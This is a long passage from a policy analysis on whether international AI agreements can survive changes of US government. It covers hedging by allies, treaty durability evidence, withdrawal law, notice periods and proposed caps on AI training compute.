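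Pooling resources could make this insurance cheaper. After the June order, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU share computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. On 2 December, the European Commission and seven EU countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) launched a smaller version, the European Future AI Initiative, which combines public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory (Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026)).

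Countries that build their own data centres still depend on the United States, because most data centres run on chips that American companies design. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped how many advanced chips Poland, a NATO ally, could buy. Trump rescinded the rule a few months later. Polish officials had reason to welcome that reversal, but they had also learned that access to chips can depend on who is president.

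Geist (2026), a Canadian commentary, warned that a country taking a middle-power approach risks "becoming a middling power in AI". The Oxford professor Sandra Wachter told Nolan that Europe might do better with smaller, more efficient models, if they are only a few percentage points less capable. Such models would cover much ordinary work in hospitals and offices, but they would help less against hackers using the strongest models.

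Building testing skill costs far less than building a supercomputer, but testers need models to practise on. Models whose weights anyone can download partly meet that need, since no government can switch off a copy already on a British server. Testers can use them to keep their methods current, so that they are ready when access to closed models returns.

### Delivering in stages and letting obligations lapse

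A government that delivers everything at the start has nothing left to withhold if its partner leaves. Suppose two countries each have ten sets of confidential test results to share. If one hands over all ten on the day of signing, it could get nothing in return. If they exchange one set a month, neither can be more than one set ahead. Exchanging in stages also gives a new government a reason to continue, because it would lose the remaining benefits by leaving.

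The United States has used this method in selling AI chips. In May 2025 it agreed to let the United Arab Emirates buy large numbers of them, and Bloomberg reported that October that officials had issued the first licences only after the Emirates made concrete plans to invest in America. Instalments suit chips and test results better than urgent warnings, because a government that learns of a dangerous flaw in a widely used model should not withhold the news until its partner has something to trade.

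Obligations can also lapse when the other side leaves. OpenAI's safety framework has a similar clause about competitors. In a 1936 arms control agreement, Britain, France and the United States limited battleships to 35,000 tons but allowed themselves to exceed the limit if outsiders did. Japan stayed out, and in 1938 the three raised the limit to 45,000 tons.

A lapse clause protects the remaining side from exploitation, but if the obligation is a safety measure, everyone may be less safe once it ends. A better clause ends the benefits and keeps the safety duties. Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allows for this by letting testing bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU certify high-risk AI systems for the European market. If that country ended the agreement, its companies would lose the convenience of testing at home but would still have to meet the EU's standards to sell there.

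### How China and the United States discount each other's promises

Chinese officials often complain that American commitments change with the government. In April 2021, after Biden had rejoined the Paris climate agreement, the foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian said the United States came and went as it liked and compared its return to a truant going back to class. A government white paper in June 2019 accused American negotiators of backtracking three times in trade talks under a single president, so Chinese officials do not blame elections alone.

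These complaints concern climate and trade, and they may overstate how much Chinese officials discount American promises. Xi still made the agreement on nuclear weapons with Biden, who had only two months left in office. That agreement required little of China, so China would have lost little if Trump had dropped it. China would have more to lose from a reversal if an agreement required it to slow its AI development first.

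Xi has led China since 2012, so American sceptics worry less about a change of leadership there than about cheating. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, compares a possible AI agreement with two older treaties. Japan left the naval limits of 1922 openly, after the other powers had spent years planning their fleets around them. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly built a huge programme. R Street argues that AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage to measure, and recommends talks and a crisis hotline without binding limits. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, suspects that China might enter negotiations to slow American progress. He recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

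Each side's suspicion calls for a different remedy. Staged delivery and lapse clauses would limit China's losses if a new president withdrew, but they would not reveal a secret Chinese project, so American officials would also need some form of inspection. Large data centres are hard to hide and use a lot of electricity, so inspectors could count computing capacity more easily than R Street's comparison implies, although capacity is a poor guide to what a model can do.

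### Can hedging bring on the exit it fears?

Partners that can manage without the United States also give it fewer reasons to stay. An American president who sees allies building rival institutions may conclude they have already given up on cooperation, and a sceptical Congress may ask why it should fund joint work with them.

Whether hedging is a mistake depends on how much it raises the chance of a reversal. Suppose a partner would lose 100 in a reversal that has a 40 percent chance of happening, for an expected loss of 40. A hedge that involves a certain loss of 15 but halves the damage from a reversal would reduce the expected total to 35 (15 plus a 40 percent chance of losing 50). But if hedging raised the chance of a reversal to 60 percent, the expected total would be 45, which is worse than not hedging. In this example, hedging is worthwhile as long as the chance of a reversal stays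 below 50 percent.

There is little evidence so far that hedging has driven the United States away. American officials issued the June order about a week after the EU and Canada announced their plans, but they did so because of a flaw in the models' safeguards. They do seem to resist some hedges. Nolan reported that the economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, thought the Commission had weakened its rules on buying European because of pressure from Washington. Hedges that take business from American companies are therefore the riskiest. A testing team costs those companies nothing, and the United States can benefit from its work.

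Hedging may even make some exits less likely, because a government that threatens to leave in order to win concessions has less to gain if its partners can carry on without it.

### What can a coalition restrain without the United States?

The second objection is harder to answer. Lewis thinks any AI agreement without China has limited value, and one without the United States would have even less. Werbach likewise argued that solving the hard problems of overseeing AI requires both countries. Even if all nine governments on the Dutch list kept their promises, Google, Meta and every Chinese developer could still ignore the Paris Call.

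Middle powers have some influence over the supply of AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese and Korean companies supply essential materials and memory. Kerry cites joint research finding that no country, including the United States and China, can build AI entirely alone. Neither the September appeal nor the Paris Call mentions using this influence. A government that tried to use it would risk American retaliation.

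Partners can also use access to their markets as leverage. The EU can make testing a condition of selling a model in Europe, whoever is president of the United States. But a company might respond by keeping its best model out of Europe, and the condition would not cover a model that the company uses only inside its own laboratories. The Paris Call covers internal use through the promise to be able to shut models down, but foreign governments cannot enforce that promise on a company in California.

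## Do ratified treaties last longer?

Other governments would have less reason to hedge if a ratified treaty reliably outlasted the president who signed it. Scholars long argued about whether treaties do, relying on constitutional law and a few famous cases. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko then measured how long thousands of American agreements had stayed in force and found that treaties lasted much longer than executive agreements. A government deciding how to write an AI commitment needs to know whether ratification itself makes an agreement last, and this finding does not prove that it does.

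### Thirty years of agreements

The State Department publishes *Treaties in Force*, a list of the agreements that bind the United States. A companion guide, first published in 1982, lists the agreements removed since the previous year. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko, 2019) uses both to follow 7,966 agreements that the United States made between 1982 and 2012. The study stops in 2012 because the department issued no separate lists for 2013 and 2014, so nobody can tell in which of those years an agreement ended.

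Nyarko could identify the treaties because each one sent to the Senate gets a document number. Treaties made up 5 percent of all the agreements, but 94 percent of those on extradition, 17 percent of those on human rights and 1 percent of those on defence.

About 20 percent of the agreements ended during the period, after an average of 7.3 years. That average is a poor guide to how long agreements usually last, because it leaves out the four fifths that were still in force in 2012. Nyarko therefore used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use when a trial ends while most of the patients are still alive.

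Survival analysis can include recent agreements without guessing when they will end. For each year of an agreement's life, it calculates what share of the agreements observed in that year survived it, then multiplies the yearly shares together. Suppose 10 of 100 agreements end in their first year, so 90 percent survive it. Another 40 are so recent that the records stop before their second year, so they count only toward the first-year figure. If 5 of the remaining 50 end in their second year, 90 percent survive that year too. The estimated chance of lasting two years is 90 percent of 90 percent, or 81 percent.

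Nyarko used a standard statistical model, the Cox proportional hazards model, to estimate how much more or less likely a treaty is to end in a given year than an executive agreement of the same age. The fullest versions also accounted for the subject, the partner country, the president who signed, and whether one party controlled both the White House and Congress. One version added the share of Senate seats held by the president's party. Another used a score for how easily the president could pass legislation, based on the size of each party in the Senate and how often its members voted together.

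Nyarko found that treaties lasted longer than executive agreements in every version of the analysis. A typical agreement made in 1982 had an estimated 15 percent chance of ending by 2012 if it was a treaty and 50 percent if it was an executive agreement. If the risk were constant over those 30 years, about 2 percent of treaties and 9 percent of executive agreements would end in each four-year presidential term.

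The typical agreement in this estimate is a defence agreement with Mexico signed under Ronald Reagan, because those were the most common subject, partner and president. Very few defence agreements were treaties, so the 15 percent figure depends heavily on the modelling assumption that treaties have a similar advantage in every subject.

Nyarko also checked whether treaties' advantage was larger when they were harder to get through the Senate, as signalling theory predicts. A treaty's yearly risk of ending was about 27 percent of an executive agreement's when the president had weak support in the Senate, and about 31 percent when support was strong. The difference fits the prediction but is small, and Nyarko called the evidence preliminary. Presidents needed the other party's votes to pass a treaty throughout the period, so the difficulty never varied much.

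Habit could produce the same pattern. Nyarko compared treaties to the "pinky swear", which children may treat as more serious than an ordinary promise only because they have usually kept pinky swears before. If presidents have reserved treaties for promises they mean to keep for a long time, their successors have a reason to respect the custom, because they too will want other governments to believe them.

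### Which executive agreements end early?

*Treaties in Force* does not separate agreements that Congress authorized from those that rest on the president's authority alone, called sole executive agreements. As a severe test, Nyarko therefore assumed that the few sole executive agreements were the shortest-lived and removed the shortest-lived agreements, up to a tenth of all the agreements. Treaties still lasted longer than the agreements that remained.

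Whether Congress votes before or after the president negotiates seems to matter more. Cohen (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko, “Giving the Treaty a Purpose”*, noted that agreements Congress approves afterwards may last about as long as treaties. The agreements that end sooner are mainly those that presidents make under authority Congress gave in advance. Hathaway wanted to replace treaties with agreements that Congress approves afterwards, so Nyarko's result weakens that proposal much less than it first seems to. But there are only a few such agreements, and most of the evidence on them comes from trade.

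### Why an agreement drops off the list

Swaine objected that *Treaties in Force* does not record why an agreement ended. The United States or its partner may have withdrawn, the agreement may have expired as planned, or the two governments may have replaced it. A partner worried about American reliability should care mainly about American withdrawal. Nyarko answered that a planned end date can also reflect doubts about reliability, since a government that distrusts its partner may prefer a short agreement. Swaine accepted this but thought nobody could tell how often it was true, or which side had the doubts.

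Koremenos (2019), a political scientist who studies treaty design, also rejected the idea that a long-lasting agreement shows a serious commitment. As Cohen summarizes the argument, governments may choose a short agreement so that they can ask more of each other and revise the terms later. Many of the agreements that ended may therefore have been part of a longer series. Suppose two AI institutes sign a two-year testing agreement and replace it every two years for twenty years. Once the tenth agreement was in force, Nyarko's method would count the first nine as ended, although the institutes never stopped working together.

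The list can also include agreements that nobody uses any more, which Swaine called "zombie pacts", and agreements that one side is violating. Nyarko acknowledged that researchers cannot observe which agreements officials still rely on, but saw no clear reason why treaties should fall into disuse more often than executive agreements. One possible reason is that ending a treaty attracts the Senate's attention, so a president who dislikes one may prefer to ignore it, which would make treaties look more durable than they are.

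Swaine's most serious objection is that treaties may be used for agreements that would have lasted anyway. Presidents and senators may insist on a treaty when they expect an agreement to have large benefits or costs, and such agreements may tend to last whatever their form. Treaties could therefore last longer than other agreements even if ratification did nothing to preserve them.

Nyarko partly addressed this objection by controlling for an agreement's subject, which hardly changed the result. Selection could explain the whole gap only if differences among agreements on the same subject, such as tax, mattered more than differences between subjects, such as tax and arms control. That seems unlikely for tax but more plausible for defence, where agreements range from alliances to minor arrangements about equipment. Presidents do not choose the form of an agreement at random, and Nyarko conceded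 that no test could rule out hidden differences between the agreements they send to the Senate and the others.

Cohen raised the related possibility that agreements last because they demand little. The Obama administration presented the UN convention on disability rights as a restatement of existing American law and sent it to the Senate as a treaty. It did not submit the Paris climate agreement or the Iran nuclear deal, which it needed more urgently, to the Senate. If presidents mainly send the Senate agreements they can do without, many treaties will contain easy promises that a new government has little reason to break.

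Nyarko's study still makes it hard to argue that treaties and executive agreements are interchangeable in practice. The gap in how long they last is large and remains after every control. Ratification could account for at least some of it, but the data cannot show how much.

The study is also a poor guide to AI commitments, because *Treaties in Force* covers only binding agreements, and most AI promises between governments are political commitments. Nyarko did not examine whether agreements ended after elections. The data stop before Trump's first term, when the United States left a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles and the 1992 Open Skies Treaty. Both were still in force in 2012, so they count as survivors in the study. With about 400 treaties in the data, two exits would barely change the average, but other governments probably give them more attention than hundreds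 of routine agreements on tax and extradition.

### A treaty the Senate approved without opposition

The UN climate convention shows that ratification does not always protect an agreement. The Senate approved it in 1992 by a voice vote with no opposition, and George H. W. Bush ratified it. In January 2026, after six changes of party in the White House, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw, which no other country has done.

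The climate convention's earlier history better supports the idea that ratified treaties last longer. During his first term, Trump left the Paris Agreement, which Obama had joined without Senate approval, but kept the United States in the convention, which the Senate had approved. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* says that American officials participated constructively in the convention's meetings during those years.

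However, the convention also required less than Paris. At American insistence, its aim of returning rich countries' emissions to 1990 levels by 2000 was not legally binding. A president who opposed climate policy had less to gain by leaving it than by leaving Paris. This illustrates Swaine's problem, because the agreement with the stronger legal form was also the less demanding one. Any protection the 1992 vote provided was not enough in Trump's second term.

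American participation had nearly stopped before the order. Just Security describes the United States in 2025 as a party in name only that missed important meetings and did not submit a mandatory greenhouse gas emissions report. A study that measured durability from official lists of parties would still count 2025 as a year of full membership.

The United States gave formal notice on 27 February 2026 that it was leaving the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), and its exit takes effect exactly a year later, according to *United States of America* (2026), the UN's notice to the other parties. Under the convention's terms, a country that leaves it also leaves any related protocol, as Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* explains. An AI treaty with later agreements built on it could have the same weakness, because a hostile government could leave all of them with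 a single notice.

In December 2026, the United States is still legally a party to the convention. It sent no official delegation to COP31, the convention's annual meeting, in Turkey in November (ABC News, *What to know about COP31*, 2026). Members of Congress, governors and former officials went anyway, encouraged by the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections. They promised the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility" (Volcovici, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, 2026). They cannot keep that promise while Trump is president, because only the executive branch can submit the papers for rejoining. The new Congress will have less than eight weeks before the exit takes effect, and Trump could veto any law meant to stop it.

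### Can a president leave alone?

Most legal scholars think a president can sometimes withdraw from a treaty without congressional approval. According to the American Law Institute's 2018 restatement of foreign relations law, a widely used summary by legal experts, the president can do so if the withdrawal is lawful under international law and neither the Senate's resolution of consent nor any relevant statute limits it. Withdrawal from the climate convention appears to meet these conditions. The convention allows a country to leave on a year's notice once it has been a party for three years, and neither the Senate in 1992 nor Congress since then has restricted withdrawal.

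Koh disagrees and has proposed a "mirror image rule", under which leaving an agreement would require a similar degree of approval to joining it. To leave the climate convention, a president would need either an Act of Congress or the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Trump would then have needed some Democratic votes in January 2026, because Republicans held fewer than the 60 Senate seats needed to pass most bills. The rule would give treaties much of the durability their supporters want, but courts have never adopted it (Nevitt and Patel, 2026, *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*).

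US courts have not decided whether a president can withdraw from a treaty without Congress's approval. In 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of a lawsuit over the end of the defence treaty with Taiwan. Members of Congress sued again when George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. A federal judge dismissed that case in 2002, ruling that ending a treaty was a political question that courts could not resolve.

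If a court did decide a case on the climate convention, Nevitt and Patel expect the outcome to depend on what Congress had done. In a 1952 case about Harry Truman's seizure of steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress approves of an action and weakest when Congress opposes it. When Congress has taken no position, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" where the limits are uncertain. Opponents of the withdrawal could argue that the Senate's vote in 1992 and later spending on climate programmes show that Congress wanted to stay. The administration could reply that approving a treaty does not forbid leaving it, and that Congress knew how to object, since it had passed a law requiring notice before an exit from Open Skies. Nevitt and Patel think the administration would probably win that argument.

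For treaty partners, practice matters more than the unsettled law. Presidents withdraw from treaties, Congress rarely acts in time, and courts dismiss the lawsuits. Senate approval of an AI treaty would therefore give other governments little legal protection against a later president determined to withdraw, unless senators had written limits on withdrawal into their consent. Even then, a president might refuse to accept the limits.

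### Can a later president return on the old vote?

International law makes it easy to rejoin the climate convention. A country becomes a party 90 days after it submits the necessary document, and it can then join the Paris Agreement in another 30 days. If a new president submitted the document for the convention on 20 January 2029, the United States could be back in the convention on 20 April, after nearly 26 months outside it, and in the Paris Agreement on 20 May.

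It is less clear who in the United States must agree to rejoining. An article in Just Security lists four options: the president could rely on the Senate's 1992 resolution, ask the Senate for a new one, seek a simple majority in each house of Congress, or claim the power to rejoin alone. Galbraith, who co-wrote the article, has defended the first option at length. The 1992 resolution has no expiry date and does not limit the United States to a single period of membership. Nevitt and Patel also think the resolution remains valid and expect a future president to use it.

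The Senate's consent permits a president to join a treaty but does not require it, and presidents have sometimes declined to ratify treaties after the Senate approved them. On this reading, the 1992 vote leaves the choice to each president, so one can disregard it and another can rely on it without inconsistency.

A president could then leave a treaty as easily as an executive agreement, but a sympathetic successor could rejoin it without winning 67 Senate votes again.

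Nobody has yet tested the argument, and Congress could defeat it by cancelling the old resolution. The Republican bill requiring Senate consent before the United States re-enters a climate agreement would have much the same effect. It has little chance in the Congress that meets in January, where Democrats will control both houses, but a later Congress could revive it. Even if the United States did return, other governments would wonder how long it would stay. Nevitt (2026), in *COP31 and the U.S. Retreat from Global Climate Leadership*, expected observers to judge the November meeting mainly by which countries took over the role the United States had abandoned.

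### How much durability is worth the risk of getting no treaty?

Even if ratification prolongs an agreement, a government has to weigh that benefit against the chance that the Senate will never approve it. Suppose, as an invented example, that each presidential election has a 50 percent chance of bringing a new party to the White House, and that the new party is always hostile to the commitment. If a hostile successor withdraws from a treaty 20 percent of the time and from a lighter agreement, such as a political commitment, 60 percent of the time, then each election carries a 10 percent chance of losing the treaty and a 30 percent chance of losing the lighter agreement.

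| | Treaty | Light agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving one election | 90% | 70% |
| Chance of surviving three elections | 73% | 34% |
| Chance that governments conclude it at all | 20% | 90% |
| Chance that it exists after three elections | 15% | 31% |

Once in force, the treaty has a 73 percent chance of surviving, compared with about 31 percent for the light agreement. But the treaty may never be ratified, and with that risk included, the light agreement is twice as likely to exist twelve years later. The treaty is the better choice only if its chance of ratification is above 42 percent, since 42 percent of 73 percent is about 31 percent.

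*Giving the Treaty a Purpose* quotes the legal scholars Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, who found that the Senate approved 39 percent of the treaties Obama sent it, the lowest share for any president since Truman. That is slightly below the 42 percent threshold, though the comparison is rough. The 39 percent figure probably overstates a typical agreement's chance of approval, because presidents seldom send the Senate treaties they expect it to reject. The other country's legislature can also reject a treaty, as the Philippine Senate did after the Philippines insisted on one to govern American military bases.

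A treaty's advantage over the light agreement grows with each election. If the commitment has to survive only one election, the treaty needs a 70 percent chance of ratification to be the better choice. Over six elections, or 24 years, it needs only 20 percent. Such a long period might suit a promise to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions, which governments could want for as long as the weapons exist, but it suits an agreement on how to test current models much less well.

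The threshold also depends on how often successors leave agreements of any kind. Nyarko's estimates imply much lower risks than this example. If those risks stayed constant for twelve years, about 94 percent of treaties and 76 percent of executive agreements would survive. A treaty would then need a 73 percent chance of ratification to be worth choosing over an executive agreement with a 90 percent chance of being concluded. When most agreements survive, concluding one matters more. If Swaine is right that legal form adds little durability, the treaty would need nearly the same 90 percent chance as the executive agreement.

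Governments may be able to avoid choosing between the two routes by making a light agreement first and seeking ratification later. In the original example, suppose the Senate has a 20 percent chance of approving the agreement before the first election, and the light version continues if it doesn't. The chance that some version exists after three elections is then 39 percent, higher than with either route alone. But a failed attempt in the Senate could turn a low-profile agreement into a partisan issue, and its opponents would then have a recorded vote to cite when they took office.

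For AI, the chance of turnover is the easiest of these numbers to estimate. The White House changed parties after 11 of the 20 presidential elections from 1948 to 2024, so 50 percent is a reasonable estimate. Estimating how often the new party would be hostile to the commitment is much harder, because that depends on whether its supporters want it.

The chance of ratification is unknown because no president has sent the Senate a treaty devoted to AI. No such treaty is in force, so there is also no record of how often a hostile government would leave one. Trump did not formally abandon the light agreements on testing and military AI that he inherited from Biden. This might suggest that 60 percent is too high, but only for agreements that demand as little as those did.

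## Should AI commitments be hard to leave?

A country loses little if a partner stops sharing AI test results, but it risks more if a partner abandons a limit on AI development. After holding back for years, it may have only months to catch up. Some researchers therefore want such limits to last for decades, but governments may refuse to sign agreements that their successors cannot leave.

### A limit that one election could end

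*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to work on AI much smarter than humans. The halt would last until researchers knew how to build such systems safely, which could take decades. If each of the five American presidential elections in a 20-year period had a 10 percent chance of ending the agreement, it would have a 59 percent chance of surviving all five.

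The threat of exit could weaken a limit before anyone left. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, noted that developers who expect an agreement to lapse can spend its last months preparing to expand. A government could do the same before an election in a rival country. If an American candidate who promised to leave had a 40 percent chance of winning, Chinese officials would have good reason to stockpile chips and start building data centres before the vote. American officials who noticed might then want to leave the agreement regardless of who won.

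An election can also change whether an agreement suits a country. In *Part III* of a series on chips that could enforce AI rules, Aarne and Petrie (2025) modelled two rival blocs deciding whether to keep an agreement or race. Both could prefer the agreement if they saw even a 10 percent chance that a race would end in catastrophe. This result assumed that each bloc valued winning only moderately more than the existing balance of power, and that leaving first gave a bloc at most a 75 percent chance of winning.

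The model gives each bloc fixed values, but a new government may have different ones. Suppose a government values the existing balance at 1, victory at 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe at 0. If it sees a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and a 65 percent chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided, it values leaving at 0.88, which is less than 1, so it stays. A successor that differs only in valuing victory at 2 and putting the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent would value leaving at 1.27, so it would leave.

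### Why governments want a way out

Nearly every international agreement offers some way out. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos (2016) found that 70 percent of a random sample of 234 agreements had withdrawal provisions and 19 percent had escape clauses, which let a member suspend a duty without leaving. Only 13 agreements had no withdrawal provision, escape clause or end date. The book that contains this chapter, *The Continent of International Law*, reports that just over half of environmental agreements and more than 80 percent of economic ones have a fixed term.

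*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) argues that governments may refuse to sign an agreement if they expect later events to change what it is worth to them. A fixed term protects them against this. When governments negotiated export quotas for coffee in 1962, Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. They settled on a temporary agreement and changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. Koremenos thinks the United States would probably not have joined a permanent agreement.

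Permanent agreements also take longer to negotiate. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that talks lasted twice as long when an agreement had no fixed term. If talks took four years instead of two, an American presidential election would fall during them no matter when they began.

AI gives governments an extra reason for caution, because a limit that made sense at signing may not make sense for long. Scher and colleagues would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times that many. Developers keep learning to get the same results with fewer operations. If the number needed fell by two-thirds each year, then after three years they could train a model under the cap that would have required 27 times the limit at the start. Supporters of the cap would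 then find it too loose, while governments that thought the danger had passed would find it too strict.

### Voters who want to change course

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that one generation has no right to bind the next, and calculated from mortality tables that laws and public debts should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that some debts benefit the people who inherit them, and that if laws kept expiring, everyone would be unsure of their rights.

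A party that campaigns on leaving an AI agreement and wins has a fair claim to leave it. Limits on AI could affect jobs, medicine and defence, and later voters will know more about the technology than the people who signed. But voters in other countries may have given something up in return for the commitment, and they have no say in the election. Some choices about AI are also irreversible. Unlike a limit, which a new government can repeal, the release of a dangerous model cannot be undone once people around the world have copied it.

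That argument persuades only people who already think the danger is serious, and the election is often about whether it is. It is a better argument for making exit slow and public, so that partners can adjust and voters can hear the case for staying, than for making exit impossible.

### When a treaty says nothing about leaving

According to *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012), the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has at least thirteen articles on ending or leaving treaties, which apply when a treaty has no such rules of its own. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. A country may always leave a treaty if every other party consents. Without that consent, it may leave a treaty that has no exit rules only if the parties meant to allow exit or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give at least twelve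 months' notice.

A country can also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if nobody foresaw the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis for the treaty, and the change radically transforms what the country still has to do. A change of government is unlikely to qualify. Hungary's communist government agreed with Czechoslovakia in 1977 to build dams on the Danube, and its elected successor declared the treaty over in 1992. The International Court of Justice ruled against Hungary in 1997, finding that the political changes were not closely enough tied to the treaty's purpose and that advances in environmental knowledge were not completely unforeseen.

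Finke suggests that a country might invoke this rule if a state outside an AI agreement came close to overtaking its members. But the country could hardly call that unforeseen if the drafters had discussed it.

A treaty with no withdrawal clause could leave a hostile government with no lawful way out, but that government might cheat instead. Finke thinks violations become more likely when an agreement leaves its members too little freedom, especially if they cannot physically stop one another from breaking it. Partners would learn of a secret violation much later than they would learn of a formal notice of withdrawal.

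### Notice periods and fixed terms

An agreement can let countries leave but require long notice. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes the theory that governments join more readily when they know they can leave, and worry less about sudden exits when everyone has to wait. Huikuri (2023) notes that a country can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time, but the Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a country withdraws. An AI agreement could similarly require a country that left to keep its former partners' test results confidential.

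Finke surveyed agreements on weapons and the environment that might serve as models for AI commitments. The paper lists the notice period for withdrawing from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but the treaty requires three.

| Agreement | Planned duration | Notice | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan, which ended it for everyone |
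| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, later made indefinite | Three months | North Korea, though many states reject its exit |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody |
| Ozone convention and Montreal Protocol (1985, 1987) | No end date | One year, after the first four | Nobody |
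| START, on nuclear arms (1991) | 15 years | Six months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | One year, after the first three | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | One year | Nobody |

All three American exits came under a president who had taken the White House from the other party. Several of the weapons treaties allow withdrawal only when "extraordinary events" have endangered a country's supreme interests, but each country judges that for itself. George W. Bush cited threats from terrorists and rogue states when he left the missile treaty. A government hostile to a treaty with this clause must give a reason for leaving, but it doesn't need other governments to accept that reason.

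None of these notice periods is as long as a presidential term. If a new president gave notice on the first day in office, the next president could cancel it only if the period lasted at least four years. Biden was able to cancel the US withdrawal from the World Health Organization in 2021 only because Trump had given the required year's notice in the last year of his first term.

If a commitment has a fixed term, a hostile government can end it even more easily, by declining to renew it. New START, the successor to START, was due to expire on 5 February 2021, 16 days after Joe Biden took office. Trump had not extended it, and Biden extended it two days before the deadline. The treaty permitted only one extension, and it expired in February 2026. Finke recommends a five-year term for AI, which would end in a different year of the presidential cycle each time, so one renewal in four would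 come up in the first year of a presidential term.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a better renewal rule, under which no single government could end the treaty by refusing to renew. *The Continent of International Law* notes that governments were still negotiating the treaty's duration six years after talks began. They agreed on 25 years, after which a majority of members could extend it for everyone. In 1995 the members made it indefinite.

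### Finke's five-year agreement

None of the treaties Finke surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Finke looked for such conditions for a cap on the computing power used to train an AI model. Finke assumes that the members are China and the NATO countries, that a few other states could still develop advanced AI, and that members cannot switch off one another's data centres.

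Finke judged possible conditions for relaxing the cap by their accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, in that order of importance. A condition is accurate if it reflects whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies are trying to satisfy it on paper. It preserves sovereignty if a member that changes its mind has a plausible way out. It is verifiable if everyone can tell when it is met, and it has precedent if earlier treaties used it successfully.

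| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
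| Conditions that members write later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress in safety is the most accurate condition, but nobody knows how to define it well. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from an AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If a treaty had relied on the first test, members could have lifted the cap too early. A hostile government could also push for an easy test and then leave without breaking any rules.

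Finke therefore recommended that the cap start immediately and run for five years while a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax it. The conditions for relaxing it would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree on these conditions in time, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer also left the hard decisions for later, but it imposed no binding cuts in the meantime.

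A member could withdraw because of extraordinary events on four months' notice. Finke imagined an outside state that had been far behind but had acquired enough chips to train a model at the cap and was starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction time for a very large data centre was twelve months, but one company had completed a facility in about four. With a longer notice period, the outsider might catch up before members were free to respond. Most of the 86 agreements studied in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) have longer notice periods, with four months at the 28th percentile. If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would include no withdrawal clause.

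This notice period is designed for outside threats and protects much less against the result of a member's own election. Suppose the agreement began in July 2027 and a hostile American president took office on 20 January 2029. If the president gave notice that day, the United States would be free of its commitments on 20 May. To have a data centre ready by then, a partner that needed twelve months to build one would have had to start in May 2028, more than five months before the election.

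A hostile president could also wait until 2032, when extending the cap would require the members' agreement and one refusal might be enough to end it. Finke mentions that a smaller group of members could have the power to decide, which would help. Drafters could also set the notice period for withdrawal at four months if an independent body confirmed that an outsider was catching up, and two years otherwise.

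### Limits that continue until it is safe to lift them

Scher and colleagues chose the opposite default. Their restrictions would continue until governments had met several conditions. According to Finke, these include a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. A hostile government would have to convince the other members that the conditions had been met, withdraw, or break the rules, because it could not wait for the agreement to expire.

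For the same reason, the agreement would be harder to reach. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not exist and propose building up to it in stages.

Their agreement would let members change the computing thresholds after it takes effect, so that it can stay up to date. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern it. Under *Article XIV* of a related draft treaty, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a majority of that treaty's council could change definitions and methods, but every member would have to accept a change to the treaty's purposes. Members would also meet every three years to review how the treaty was working.

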